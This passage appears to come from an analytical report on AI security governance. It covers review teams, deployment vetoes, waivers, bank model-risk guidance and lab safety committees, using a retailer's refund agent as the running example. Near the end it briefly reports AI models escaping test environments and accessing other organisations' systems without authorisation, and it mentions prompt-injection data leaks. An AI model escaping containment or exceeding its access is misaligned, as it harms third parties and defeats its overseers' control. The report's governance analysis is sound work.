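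In the federated arrangement, the reviewer works for the customer-service division and knows how often customers change their email addresses. The wholesale division's reviewer applies the same standard to an agent that credits trade customers' accounts. If one reviewer counts a credit as a refund and the other doesn't, only one of the two agents needs an employee's approval above £100. The customer-service reviewer may also fix the split refund in their own division without telling the wholesale division.

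Dividing the reviewers can also make decisions slower. With eight requests a week, four reviewers who share one queue take an average of about three and a half working days to reach a decision. If each of four divisions has one reviewer and two requests a week, the average rises to two weeks in the same queue model, because one reviewer can be idle while another has five systems waiting. To match the shared queue, each reviewer would have to cut the average review from two days to about a day and a half. Local knowledge might save that much time, but the retailer should check before it splits the team.

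An embedded security engineer joins while the product team is still deciding what the agent should do, so the engineer can object to the agent's email-change tool before anyone builds it. Resolving the objection then takes an hour's argument instead of a rewrite. Six months later, the same engineer has designed half of the agent's controls and the team's bonus depends on a launch before Christmas, so the engineer will find it hard to report that the agent isn't ready.

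Capture is hard to detect, since a captured reviewer and a reviewer with an unusually careful team both report few problems. The retailer could ask a reviewer from elsewhere to re-examine some of the engineer's approvals without seeing the original ratings. It could also have the CISO pay the engineer and decide on the engineer's promotions, and let someone outside the team make the final decision.

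### AWS's Security Guardians

AWS embeds security help in its product teams but keeps the decision central. It trains some members of those teams as security champions, called Security Guardians, to do part of the security function's work there. AWS started the programme because its product teams grew faster than its security team, however many experts it hired.

A Guardian helps the product team start its threat model during design, checks that developers build the agreed protections, and takes part in security testing. When the team is ready for review, the Guardian first evaluates its design documents, threat model, automated findings and readiness for penetration testing. An engineer from the central application security team then does the final review, which every product must go through before launch. The product team remains accountable for the product's security.

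AWS reports that the programme led to 22.5% fewer medium- and high-severity findings during security review and cut the time to review a new service or feature by about 26.9%. AWS's follow-up, *How to build a Security Guardians program to distribute security ownership*, specifies that the time saving applied when a Guardian was involved. AWS doesn't give the number of reviews, the period they covered or the method of comparison.

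If AWS compared teams that had a Guardian with teams that didn't, the two groups probably differed from the start. Guardians volunteer, or their teams nominate them. AWS began with people its reviewers already knew were interested in security, and it describes typical early adopters as teams that already prioritize security.

Teams with Guardians could have fewer serious findings because a larger share of them are careful. Suppose, hypothetically, that a review produces six serious findings for a careful team and ten for any other team, with or without a Guardian. If three quarters of the teams with Guardians and one quarter of the teams without them are careful, the two groups average seven and nine findings respectively. Teams with Guardians then have 22% fewer findings, even though the Guardians had no effect.

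The bias could also run the other way and make a programme look less useful than it was. AWS suggests recruiting teams with high-risk products, and if a programme were full of such teams, their reviews would probably produce more findings than average.

Fewer findings in the final review could mean that Guardians caught flaws earlier, as AWS intends, or that the central engineers looked less closely at work a Guardian had already checked. To tell which, a company would have to count the flaws found after launch.

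The time saving doesn't include the Guardians' own work, which AWS puts at about four hours per review, plus 3.5 hours a month on other tasks. At the retailer, where a review takes two days, a saving of 26.9% would free about 4.3 hours of a reviewer's time but use about four hours of a developer's, so the company would save hardly any labour overall. It would still gain if it can't hire more security reviewers, because the queue depends on their hours.

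Guardians already have full-time jobs, so they need a reason to keep doing reviews. AWS awards them coloured belts and sends senior leaders a quarterly newsletter that includes the number and impact of the reviews each has completed. Recognition from outside the product team may make it easier for Guardians to resist pressure from within it, but counting completed reviews encourages them to finish reviews more than to look for problems.

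AWS's *SEC11-BP08 Build a program that embeds security ownership in workload teams* rates the risk of having no security champions programme as "Low", and says the security team must still validate the product teams' decisions. It also suggests embedding professional security engineers instead where reporting lines and accountability are important. The retailer could test champions by choosing half of its volunteers by lot to train in spring, training the rest in autumn, and comparing the two groups over the summer. With sixteen product teams the result would be rough, but it wouldn't depend on which teams were keenest.

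### Microsoft's deputy CISOs

Microsoft changed its security structure after a 2023 breach in which a hacking group known as Storm-0558 got into email accounts that Microsoft hosted, including those of US officials. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul", as TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* recounts. In 2024, Microsoft set up a Cybersecurity Governance Council and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, named 13 deputy CISOs for areas such as Azure, Microsoft 365, AI and gaming.

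Igor Tsyganskiy, who had become Microsoft's CISO at the end of 2023, also wanted specialist help. In SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*, Mark Russinovich, the deputy CISO for Azure, argues that some risk decisions require deep knowledge of a product and long conversations with its engineers, which one person can't manage for all of Microsoft. His colleague Ann Johnson compares the deputy CISOs to the business information security officers that large banks have long appointed for divisions such as retail banking.

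By the time of those interviews there were 14 deputies, each reporting to Tsyganskiy and, where relevant, to the head of the product. The arrangement is federated, but the deputies also make decisions together as a council. According to the *Cybersecurity* section of Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2025, the council approves the company's security risk assessment and determines the appropriate level of risk.

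A second reporting line protects a reviewer from capture only if the two lines lead to different people. Russinovich reported to Tsyganskiy, the CISO, and to Scott Guthrie, who led the cloud and AI division. According to the annual report, the CISO also reported to the head of that division. A disagreement about Azure between its engineers and the security function could therefore have reached the executive who ran Azure. The CISO had another route because he was among the executives who briefed the board, which reviewed cyber security at least quarterly. At AWS, by contrast, the security team reported directly to the chief executive.

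Microsoft has kept adjusting the structure. Its *Securing our future* (2025) announced three more deputy CISO functions, for European regulations, internal operations, and partners and suppliers. SecurityWeek has also reported that Microsoft promoted two executives to "Operating CISO", both reporting directly to Tsyganskiy.

All 14 deputies inventoried and ranked their risks, which Microsoft says created a shared view across the company. That addresses a common weakness of federated arrangements, in which each division knows only its own problems. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), the July progress report, states that phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication covered 99.97% of user-device pairs and that the company had removed public access from more than 732,000 resources.

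The deputies don't deserve sole credit for these figures, which come from a programme with the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names Deputy CISOs, Governance Council to Manage Security Push*. A central team of that size might have done as well. The figures also measure how widely Microsoft has applied its protections, not how many attacks have succeeded.

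### The Ministry of Defence stops accrediting systems

In May 2023, the UK Ministry of Defence announced a more drastic change. It was ending the system in which its accreditors approved each system centrally, much as American officials grant an Authorization to Operate. The ministry's reason was that programmes often "bolted on" security at the end of development, after the accreditation process.

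Accreditation had also confused people about who was responsible. Think Digital Partners' *How is the Ministry of Defence embracing Secure by Design* (2024) describes the certificate as a "get out of jail free" card for suppliers. Once a supplier had one, it had no further obligations, and any breach became the ministry's problem and its fault. Under the ministry's new approach, Secure by Design, suppliers must attest that their systems are secure.

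The ministry tried the approach with 40 programmes for a year before the formal launch in July 2023. The Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design Requirements* (2023) sets out who does what:

- A senior responsible owner is accountable for the system's security throughout its life and must publish a risk appetite, meaning how much risk the project may accept.
- The delivery team appoints and pays its own security lead, who reviews the risks with the team's leader at least every quarter.
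- Cyber security assessors, many of them in what used to be accreditors' posts, independently examine whether the team has followed the rules.

The team must fix any compliance failures before the system handles the ministry's data. It must also give central specialists access to its risk register so they can spot weaknesses that several systems share.

If the retailer copied this, the head of customer service would be the senior responsible owner, and the refund agent's team would pay for its own security lead. That lead would face the same pressures as any embedded engineer. Protection against capture would come from the assessor, whom the team doesn't choose, and from the central specialists, who might notice the split refund in several teams' registers.

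Evidence about the results is thin. In February 2025, the ministry acknowledged that its policy hadn't fully answered the questions of people trying to apply it, and rewrote the guidance. Two months later, the Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design Problem Book* (2025) asked companies and universities for help with four unsolved problems:

1. how to train enough people
2. how to cope when the people involved can't share all their information
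3. how to apply the approach when a project is little more than a statement of need
4. how to keep it going for equipment that stays in service for decades

Lack of information is a central problem for the new arrangement, because owners can't judge a risk they don't know about. A supplier may withhold design details because of export restrictions or trade secrets, and the ministry may withhold its threat models from the supplier in case they reach an adversary. The retailer's head of customer service would have a milder version of this problem when signing off on an agent built on another company's model.

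In August 2025, the ministry claimed "significant progress" but gave no figures for breaches, delays or costs. That December, the minister Al Carns told Parliament that the ministry regularly reviews its own cyber resilience under a scheme called GovAssure and reports to the Cabinet Office every year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025).

AWS, Microsoft and the ministry started from different problems, but all three kept some security staff who don't answer only to the product team. The retailer has four reviewers, probably too few to place one in every division. TechTarget notes that federated models need skilled people in each business unit and suit organisations whose security is already mature. A central team with a champion in each product team would be a more realistic start for the retailer.

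### Who owns AI security

Surveys suggest that many companies divide responsibility for AI in a way none of these three organisations would recommend. Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence* summarises research in which dedicated AI teams, IT departments and cross-functional groups shared decisions about deploying AI, while more than half of respondents said their security team was mainly responsible for protecting it.

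*Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), a survey by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, puts the figure at 53% of 300 IT and security professionals, who answered online in summer 2025. Google commissioned and paid for the survey and helped to write the questionnaire, while the Alliance analysed the answers. Even if the 300 were a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 47% to 59%, so it may not be a majority. Product managers might also have given a different answer about who leads.

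The survey's headline claim, that mature governance best predicts readiness for AI, rests on correlations. For example, 46% of organisations with comprehensive policies reported early adoption of AI agents, against 25% of those with partial guidelines. A large, well-funded company is likely to have both the policies and the agents, so writing a policy won't necessarily make a company ready.

IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports a more recent survey of 113 CISOs, which the advisory firm IANS carried out with the recruiter Artico Search. IANS concludes that companies deployed AI first and left security teams responsible for decisions they hadn't made. The CISOs had made more progress with documents than with checks:

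| Measure | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| A separate AI policy | 66% |
| A formal register of approved AI tools | 60% |
| Periodic checks of the AI inventory | 23% |
| AI-specific red teaming | 16% |

About 71% had never tested their AI systems with simulated attacks, and 37% didn't consider such testing a priority. Jeff Brown, who advises IANS's clients, thinks the most common gap in governance is the lack of a defined risk appetite. Without one, divided responsibility is harder to manage. If the head of customer service hasn't decided how much fraud to tolerate, the CISO has to guess, and will probably get the blame if the guess is wrong.

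Neither survey shows whether the security team could have stopped a deployment, since a team can be responsible for protecting a system without any say over its launch.

### Agents that belong to different organisations

However a company divides the work, its chief executive can settle a dispute between two divisions, but nobody has that power when the refund agent deals with another company's agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, sorts multi-agent systems into three tiers according to the minimum set of rules that binds all the agents. The last column of the table applies the tiers to the retailer.

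| Tier | Who governs | Why one agent's owner can trust another agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent | It deployed them all | The refund agent asks the retailer's own fraud-checking agent about a claim |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept shared rules, and each runs its own agents | The shared framework vouches for the participants | The refund agent asks a courier's agent about a parcel, under terms both companies have signed |
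| Open environment | No central authority, only standards that people adopt voluntarily | It has verified the other agent, or there is no trust | A customer's personal agent emails the refund agent |

"Federated" means something different here than it does in "federated security team". A division that ignores the CISO's standard is still part of the same company, whereas the retailer can only hold the courier to their agreement.

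The courier example shows why reviewing each agent separately isn't enough. Suppose a customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived. The refund agent asks the courier's agent, which finds no delivery scan and treats the retailer's enquiry as evidence that the parcel is lost. It replies "lost", the refund agent takes this as confirmation, and the retailer refunds the customer. Both agents follow their own company's rules, but each relies on the other for evidence that neither has. The retailer's and courier's reviewers could each approve their own company's agent without noticing this flaw.

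Reid and colleagues identify four governance practices that become harder when agents interact, and all four are difficult here. Attribution, or working out who caused the loss, requires both companies' logs. Authorisation is unclear because the retailer never gave the courier's agent the power to approve refunds, yet that agent's reply has the effect of approving one. Oversight is difficult because the retailer's staff can see only one side of the exchange, and the agents may finish it before anyone looks. Evaluation requires testing both agents together, which neither company can do alone.

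The two CISOs could solve most of this by contract. The contract could require the courier's agent to send the scan record with every answer, and require both companies to keep logs the other can inspect and to run a joint test whenever either changes its model. It could also specify who pays for a wrong answer. The refund limit in the retailer's own payment service still applies, whatever the courier's agent replies.

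In an open environment, where there is no contract to rely on, Reid and colleagues recommend starting from distrust, and containing and verifying every interaction. The refund agent already treats each email as if an attacker wrote it, so an email from a customer's agent adds no new kind of access, but customers' agents could send many more emails. If 5,000 of them learned that claiming a broken kettle brings a quick £35, the retailer could lose £175,000 without any customer making more than one claim, so a monthly cap for each customer wouldn't help. The refund agent's daily spending limit would limit the loss.

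Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that companies in mid-2026 rarely deliberately connected agents across business functions. Most agents that dealt with outsiders had narrow tasks and strict limits. The report offers a way to analyse these systems but doesn't measure how often they fail, so the retailer can't use it to estimate how likely the courier problem is.

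Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there, but they also observe that consumers' agents are starting to use companies' customer-facing services. The retailer made that choice when it let the refund agent answer email from anyone, probably without considering that some senders might be agents. Its inventory should therefore record which outside agents can reach each system, as well as which ones the retailer has agreed to deal with.

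## Who can block a deployment, and how

The head of customer service wants the refund agent live on Monday. On Friday afternoon the reviewer finds the account takeover and writes "not ready" on the form. Whether the agent still launches on Monday depends on how much authority the company has given the reviewer.

### From advice to a veto

| Form of authority | What happens on Monday | Who can change that |
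|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The agent launches if the head of customer service still wants it to | The head of customer service |
| A block that an executive can overrule | The agent waits unless the chief operating officer signs an order to launch | The chief operating officer |
| A final veto | The agent waits until the team fixes the flaw | Only the reviewer |
| An automatic gate | The payment service rejects the agent's requests because the inventory shows no completed review | Whoever can edit the gate or the inventory |
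| Power to withdraw | The agent may launch, but the security function can switch it off afterwards | Whoever can order a restart |

If a reviewer can only advise, a launch goes ahead unless someone acts to stop it. The power to block makes stopping the default, and anyone who overrules the reviewer has to sign for the decision. A chief operating officer, for example, will probably ask for an explanation of a risk such as account takeover before signing. If customers' addresses later leak, the company can find out who approved the launch.

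A final veto means that no executive may reverse the CISO's refusal, though the board can still replace the CISO or change the rule for future deployments. The retailer could reserve the final veto for a few findings, such as exposure of another customer's data, and let an executive overrule refusals based on other findings.

Official authority and technical control can belong to different people. A payments engineer can stop the refund agent by cancelling its password, even if no policy gives the engineer that right. A CISO with a written veto but no access to the payment service has to ask that engineer to stop the agent, which may take longer outside working hours.

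### Letting a score decide

With an automatic gate, people argue about what to block earlier, when someone chooses the gate's condition. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes such a gate for regulators and insurers. It scores each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. In high-risk uses, the gate approves the deployment only if every score reaches the threshold for that country and purpose.

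Suppose the threshold is 70 for every score and the refund agent scores 90, 85, 88, 92 and 62. Its average is 83.4, but the gate blocks it because the 62 is below the threshold. Where human safety is at stake, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also reach the threshold, so a score of 74 with a margin of 6 would fail too.

The software checks that the required evidence is present before it calculates any scores. If any evidence is missing, it blocks the deployment or refers the decision to a person. An approved system receives a signed certificate with a stated scope, an expiry date and sometimes conditions, such as extra logging or a human veto. The issuer can revoke the certificate after a serious incident or a change in the law.

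Saparning defines the formula's risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, and its third-party score as the size of the harm to others. Under these definitions, a more dangerous system gets higher scores and passes more easily. Both scales presumably run the other way, with 100 as the safest, but the definitions leave that out. A gate programmed exactly as defined would block the safest systems, so people need to check a gate before they rely on it.

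A gate also needs protection from tampering by the people whose deployments it can block. If the retailer's product teams can mark their own agents as reviewed, the payment service will block unreviewed agents only from teams that report their status honestly.

### Switching off a running system

A refusal before launch delays the retailer, while one after launch interrupts a service that customers are using, and whoever decides may have to do so in the middle of the night.

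The retailer could let the engineer on call pause the refund agent for up to 24 hours without asking anyone. The agent's spending limit of £500 a day covers only about fourteen £35 refunds, so a mistaken pause would inconvenience few people. But an account takeover could expose more addresses every hour, and no spending limit would stop that. It therefore makes sense to let many people pause the agent and very few restart it.

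The pause has to work without relying on the agent to stop itself. The engineer cancels the agent's access to the payment service and the mail server, then checks for unfinished jobs, such as a refund that went through without a reply to the customer. Staff should practise this when there is no incident.

If the product team can restart the agent the next morning, the security function can only interrupt it. The retailer could require either a fix that passes a retest or a signed risk acceptance before anyone switches the agent back on. None of this helps if nobody notices the problem, as in the seven weeks of attacks on Meta's support assistant.

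### How a waiver works

Many refusals end in a negotiated exception. The refund agent still pays some false claims, so it needs a risk acceptance, but it doesn't need a waiver because it meets every rule. Other systems need both a risk acceptance and a waiver.

Suppose the retailer has corrected its standard so that the £100 limit applies to all refunds on an order together. An older agent refunds trade customers through a separate payment system that can't add refunds up, and the replacement will take two months. The exception might go like this:

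1. The team leader names the rule, the agent's current version and the date by which the agent will comply. "As soon as possible" is not a date.
2. A reviewer works out the worst case. An attacker could split a large refund into small ones, and only the agent's limit of £500 a day would contain the loss.
3. The reviewer and the team agree on compensating controls, which are other protections that reduce the danger in the meantime. They cut the daily limit to £200, and an employee checks every morning for orders with more than one refund.
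4. The CISO signs the waiver to confirm that these controls are good enough for a limited time.
5. The risk owner signs a risk acceptance for the loss that remains. At £200 a day for 60 days, that is up to £12,000. If the head of trade sales can accept only £10,000, either the finance director signs or the waiver ends after 50 days.
6. The security function records both documents in the inventory. The agent's access to the payment system expires on the same day as the waiver.

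Two people sign because they are judging different things. The CISO can judge whether a morning check would catch split refunds, and the head of trade sales can judge whether the business can afford to lose £12,000. If the CISO signed for both, the security function would answer for losses in a business it doesn't run.

As with any approval, a new tool or model should end the waiver early, and the team can then apply again.

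### How waivers turn a veto into advice

Suppose the retailer's reviewers refuse 40 launches in a year. Executives grant waivers for 36 of them within a week, and the teams behind the other four fix their systems. The reviewers formally have a veto, but nine out of ten of their refusals have no lasting effect. Product managers will learn that getting a waiver is quicker than fixing a flaw.

Renewals do similar damage more slowly. If a waiver lasts 90 days and the retailer renews 80% of waivers each time they expire, the average waiver runs for 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 terms, or 450 days. With three new waivers a month, about 45 would be in force at once, compared with about nine if the retailer never renewed any. Waivers that are easy to renew can lead to the same delay as the repair plans that FedRAMP abolished.

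A high count can also mean that the rules are bad. If 30 of the 45 waivers concern one rule, the CISO should probably rewrite that rule. If the waivers concern many rules but one executive signed most of them, that executive is treating refusals as advice. The retailer could require a more senior signature for each renewal, or limit how many waivers a division may hold, so that the head of a division at its limit has to close an old waiver to get a new one.

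### Model validation in American banks

US banks have had a written version of the power to block a deployment since 2011, when the Federal Reserve issued guidance known as SR 11-7. The guidance covers "model risk", the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model, such as one that predicts which borrowers will default, is wrong or misused. It calls for validation, a check by people who did not build the model and have no stake in the result.

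The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, adopted the same guidance. Under that guidance (FDIC, 2024), people need incentives, competence and influence to challenge a model effectively. Their influence comes from explicit authority, stature in the organisation and the support of senior managers. A bank can demonstrate this influence with a pattern of cases in which validation led to changes in a model or its use. The retailer could test its reviewers' influence by counting the launches that changed because of them.

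Under the guidance, if validators find significant deficiencies in a model, the bank should either not use it or use it only under very tight constraints until the deficiencies are resolved. If they are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. Risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict the use of models. They may also grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation procedures, but these should come with deadlines and limits on use. Internal auditors check whether validations happen on time and whether the bank enforces its limits.

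The guidance provides for blocking a deployment and for controlled waivers, but leaves unclear whether a chief executive may overrule a block. It covers the soundness of decisions rather than security, so a credit model could pass validation while running on an insecure server.

In April 2026 the regulators withdrew SR 11-7. The replacement, SR 26-2, is in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps the idea of effective challenge by experts with enough independence and influence to bring about changes, but is much less definite about blocking:

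| | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to restrict a model | Control staff should have it | The section on roles leaves it out |
| Serious flaws | No use, or use under very tight constraints, until someone resolves them | Corrective action may be warranted |
| Use before validation | Possible with compensating controls, for instance when data is scarce | Possible with suitable controls, for instance when there is an urgent business need |
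| Regular review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |

The "urgent business need" matters most for a launch, since nearly every product manager considers their own launch urgent. SR 26-2 does advise banks in such cases to inform the people affected and consider limiting the model's use.

Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't prevent a bank from keeping the old power to restrict models.

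SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a bank's statistical model of loan defaults but not an agent that reads customers' emails and pays refunds. The bank must choose suitable controls for that agent through its own risk management.

Regulators have begun to fill the gap. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a plan to request information on how banks use these systems. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cited a Reuters report that examiners had started asking about AI in routine bank examinations. The OCC (2026) has since given examiners a framework for evaluating "Super Intelligence" in areas including payments and customer service, with sections on testing, risk tiers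 and independent challenge.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee, a committee of directors, could delay a release, along with the full board, until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI also made the committee independent of management. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee.

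The committee's power became more explicit in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business and Delaware's attorney general set conditions. The committee stayed with the non-profit foundation that controls the company. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

Management can't overrule the directors' veto. But company leaders brief the directors on the safety evaluations, and the directors can't stop a release over a test result that nobody shows them.

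Outsiders also cannot easily tell how the committee uses its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays until certain safeguards were in place, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot apply the test in SR 11-7, which relies on a pattern of actual cases. The lack of public refusals could mean that staff fix problems before the committee meets, or that the committee rarely objects.

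The committee deals with both safety and security. Kolter mentioned chatbots' effects on people's mental health, the risk that malicious text could make an agent leak data, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). A retailer's CISO would recognise the data leaks and the theft, but would need other specialists for the mental health effects.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

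Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which dealt with safety in general, to approve the release of their most capable models. In the board's best-known case, a company launched a system without the reviewers' knowledge.

In a June 2024 New York Times article, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had heard that Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine, with an unreleased version of GPT-4, in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

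Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had run small trials that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand. The lack of approval is therefore undisputed, but Kokotajlo's account of how the board reacted is second-hand.

According to Keach Hagey's March 2025 report in The Wall Street Journal, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the board had approved only one. The directors had been relying on Altman's word for something they could have checked in a minute with a shared record.

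In both episodes, the rule depended on people remembering it and choosing to obey it. Microsoft had the model and the servers, so it could technically run the trials without anyone's permission. If OpenAI had kept the model on its own systems and granted access only after recording an approval, Microsoft could not have accidentally run the trials without approval. The retailer's payment service provides the same kind of control by blocking any agent without a completed review.

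The board's present role is unclear. Microsoft and OpenAI did not mention it when they published the main terms of their new agreement in October 2025.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX have each promised four layers of controls and audits for frontier models, the most capable ones. The accord gave no dates. The companies agreed on some in early December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

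| Layer | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they don't hack other systems | A roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December |
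| Committee of independent directors | Receive reports from the others and make sure that someone fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January |

*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) does not mention stopping or delaying a release in its description of any of the layers. The closest provision is that the internal team and the board committee must ensure that "any issues" are "remediated". A company could read this as requiring it to fix a model before release, but it could equally release the model, fix it later and still claim to have kept its promise.

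The external auditor only has to assess the controls, so its findings are advisory unless the company chooses to make them binding. A committee of directors may well have the power to stop a release, but that power would come from the company's own rules. OpenAI's committee, for example, already had it before the accord existed.

Companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still release a model in February that no outsider has assessed.

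The pledges are also voluntary, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

The accord covers both safety and security. Its first layer addresses cyber security, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects the last of these with recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models went beyond their test environments. Such cases require a security team, which traditionally spends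 most of its time keeping intruders out, to contain the company's own models as well.

### How much say CISOs have

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, came closer than the Cloud Security Alliance to measuring who can stop a deployment, because it asked security professionals about their involvement with AI. In its 2025 survey, 47% had helped develop their organisation's rules for AI, up from 35% a year earlier, and 40% had helped put AI systems into use, up from 29%.

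These figures suggest that security staff were gaining influence but that most still had no part in deployments. We can't tell from them how many could have blocked one, because a CISO who joins a weekly call about the refund agent counts as involved, as does one who can cancel the agent's access to the payment service. The respondents also included staff well below the CISO, some of whom may not have known what powers their CISO had.

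A survey of real decision power would ask about the last launch instead of the policy:

- Could you have stopped your organisation's most recent AI launch, and who could have overruled you?
- How many AI launches did you refuse in the past year?
- How many of those went ahead without the changes you wanted?

If 60 of 100 CISOs had the authority to block a launch but executives routinely overruled 45 of them, a survey question about formal authority would yield 60%, while one about results would yield closer to 15%.

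## Should the security function have a veto?

Knowing how many CISOs can block a launch would not settle whether the retailer's own CISO should be able to. People who favour a final veto tend to think that companies launch dangerous systems too readily, while opponents tend to think that security staff would block too many safe ones, and both can be right about the same company.

### When is a delay worth it?

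Suppose a larger company is ready to launch an agent with a 2% chance of causing a serious breach. Waiting a month for more security work would halve that chance but cost $150,000 in lost business. The delay removes one percentage point of risk, so it is worth 1% of what a breach would cost.

| Cost of a breach | Expected loss avoided by waiting | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
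| $10 million | $100,000 | $150,000 | Launch now |
| $15 million | $150,000 | $150,000 | No difference |
| $20 million | $200,000 | $150,000 | Wait |

A second month that halved the chance again would remove only half a percentage point. At the same price, it would be worthwhile only if a breach cost more than $30 million. If a breach would cost $20 million, the company should therefore wait one month and then launch, even though a 1% chance of a breach remains. (A company that a $20 million loss would bankrupt should be more cautious.)

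Now suppose that the product manager's division would bear the whole cost of the delay but only a tenth of the cost of a breach, with the rest falling on other parts of the company. The manager then gains from waiting only if a breach would cost more than $150 million. The CISO, who would take all of the blame for a breach but bear only a tenth of the cost of delay, gains from waiting if a breach would cost more than $1.5 million.

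If a breach would cost between $1.5 million and $15 million, the company should launch, but the CISO will want to wait. If it would cost between $15 million and $150 million, the company should wait, but the manager will want to launch. They can disagree with the company's interest in this way even if both are honest and careful. A CISO who bore none of the cost of delay would always have a reason to keep waiting, since each extra month makes the agent a little safer.

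Nobody knows that the chance of a breach is 2%. If it is really 1%, the break-even cost of a breach rises to $30 million, and if it is 4%, it falls to $7.5 million. No review or red-team test can reliably tell these chances apart. Writing the numbers down still helps people see whether they disagree about the chance of a breach, the damage it would do or the cost of waiting.

### The case for a veto

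The argument for a veto has four premises:

1. Product teams gain from a launch and bear little of the cost of a breach.
2. Security staff are better judges of the danger.
3. Some harms are permanent, whereas a delayed launch can still go ahead.
4. Managers ignore advice that nobody can enforce.

The premise about incentives is often true. Meta, for example, judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. If launching too early carries a 2% chance of a breach, a manager who does it will avoid a breach 49 times out of 50. The usual proposed fix is to charge each division for the breaches it causes. That could work for small, frequent losses such as false refund claims, but it works badly for rare disasters, because a manager's bonus can't fall below zero and the manager may have left by the time the breach happens.

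Security staff know more about attackers, and the refund agent's reviewer noticed an account takeover that the product team had missed. But the right decision also depends on how much harm a delay would do, which the head of customer service knows better than any reviewer. Expertise is a reason to listen to someone, but it justifies a veto only if the expert can't explain the danger or the listener has a motive to play it down. The reviewer could explain the account takeover in two minutes. An experienced reviewer's suspicion that a design will go wrong is harder to explain, and harder for anyone else to check.

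The premise about permanent harm is the most persuasive, but it applies to few launches. Nobody can take back a customer's home address once it has leaked, while the retailer can always launch a month later and will know more by then. But most of the refund agent's mistakes cost £35. Delay can also do permanent harm. Carroll's former intelligence officer believed that late software fixes had contributed to civilian deaths. The premise therefore supports a veto over launches that risk one of a short list of harms, such as exposing other people's data, but gives little support to a veto over launches in general.

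The evidence that managers ignore advice is mixed. Microsoft ran its Bing trials in India without the approval of a board that had formal authority, so formal authority can be ignored just as advice can. An adviser whose past warnings proved right may have plenty of influence without a veto. If advice is too weak, a block that an executive can overrule may be enough.

### The case against

Opponents of a veto say that security staff will block too much because they lose nothing when a launch is delayed. That is an exaggeration, because the executives who want the launch may also control the CISO's budget and career, and that pressure could even make a CISO too lenient. But the incentives are still uneven, because everyone hears about a breach that follows an approved launch, while the profit lost by blocking a safe system doesn't appear in any accounts.

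Excessive blocking is also hard to detect. When a CISO permanently blocks a launch, nobody learns whether the system would have caused a breach. If executives can overrule some refusals, the company gets some evidence, but slowly. If they overruled 20 refusals in a year and each launch had a 2% chance of causing a breach, there would be about a two-in-three chance of no breaches at all, so a year without one wouldn't prove that the CISO had been too cautious.

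A second objection is that the risk owner should decide, because they answer for the result. Someone who bears the losses from both delay and a breach has good reason to weigh them properly. The argument fails if the risk owner doesn't bear both, or if losses fall on people outside the company. If a breach would cost the company $10 million and its customers another $10 million, the company does better by launching now, although waiting would be better for everyone taken together. The head of customer service can accept refund losses on the retailer's behalf, but not a loss of privacy on a customer's behalf. Because the CISO works for the same company, a CISO's veto protects those customers only if the company expects the CISO to count their losses.

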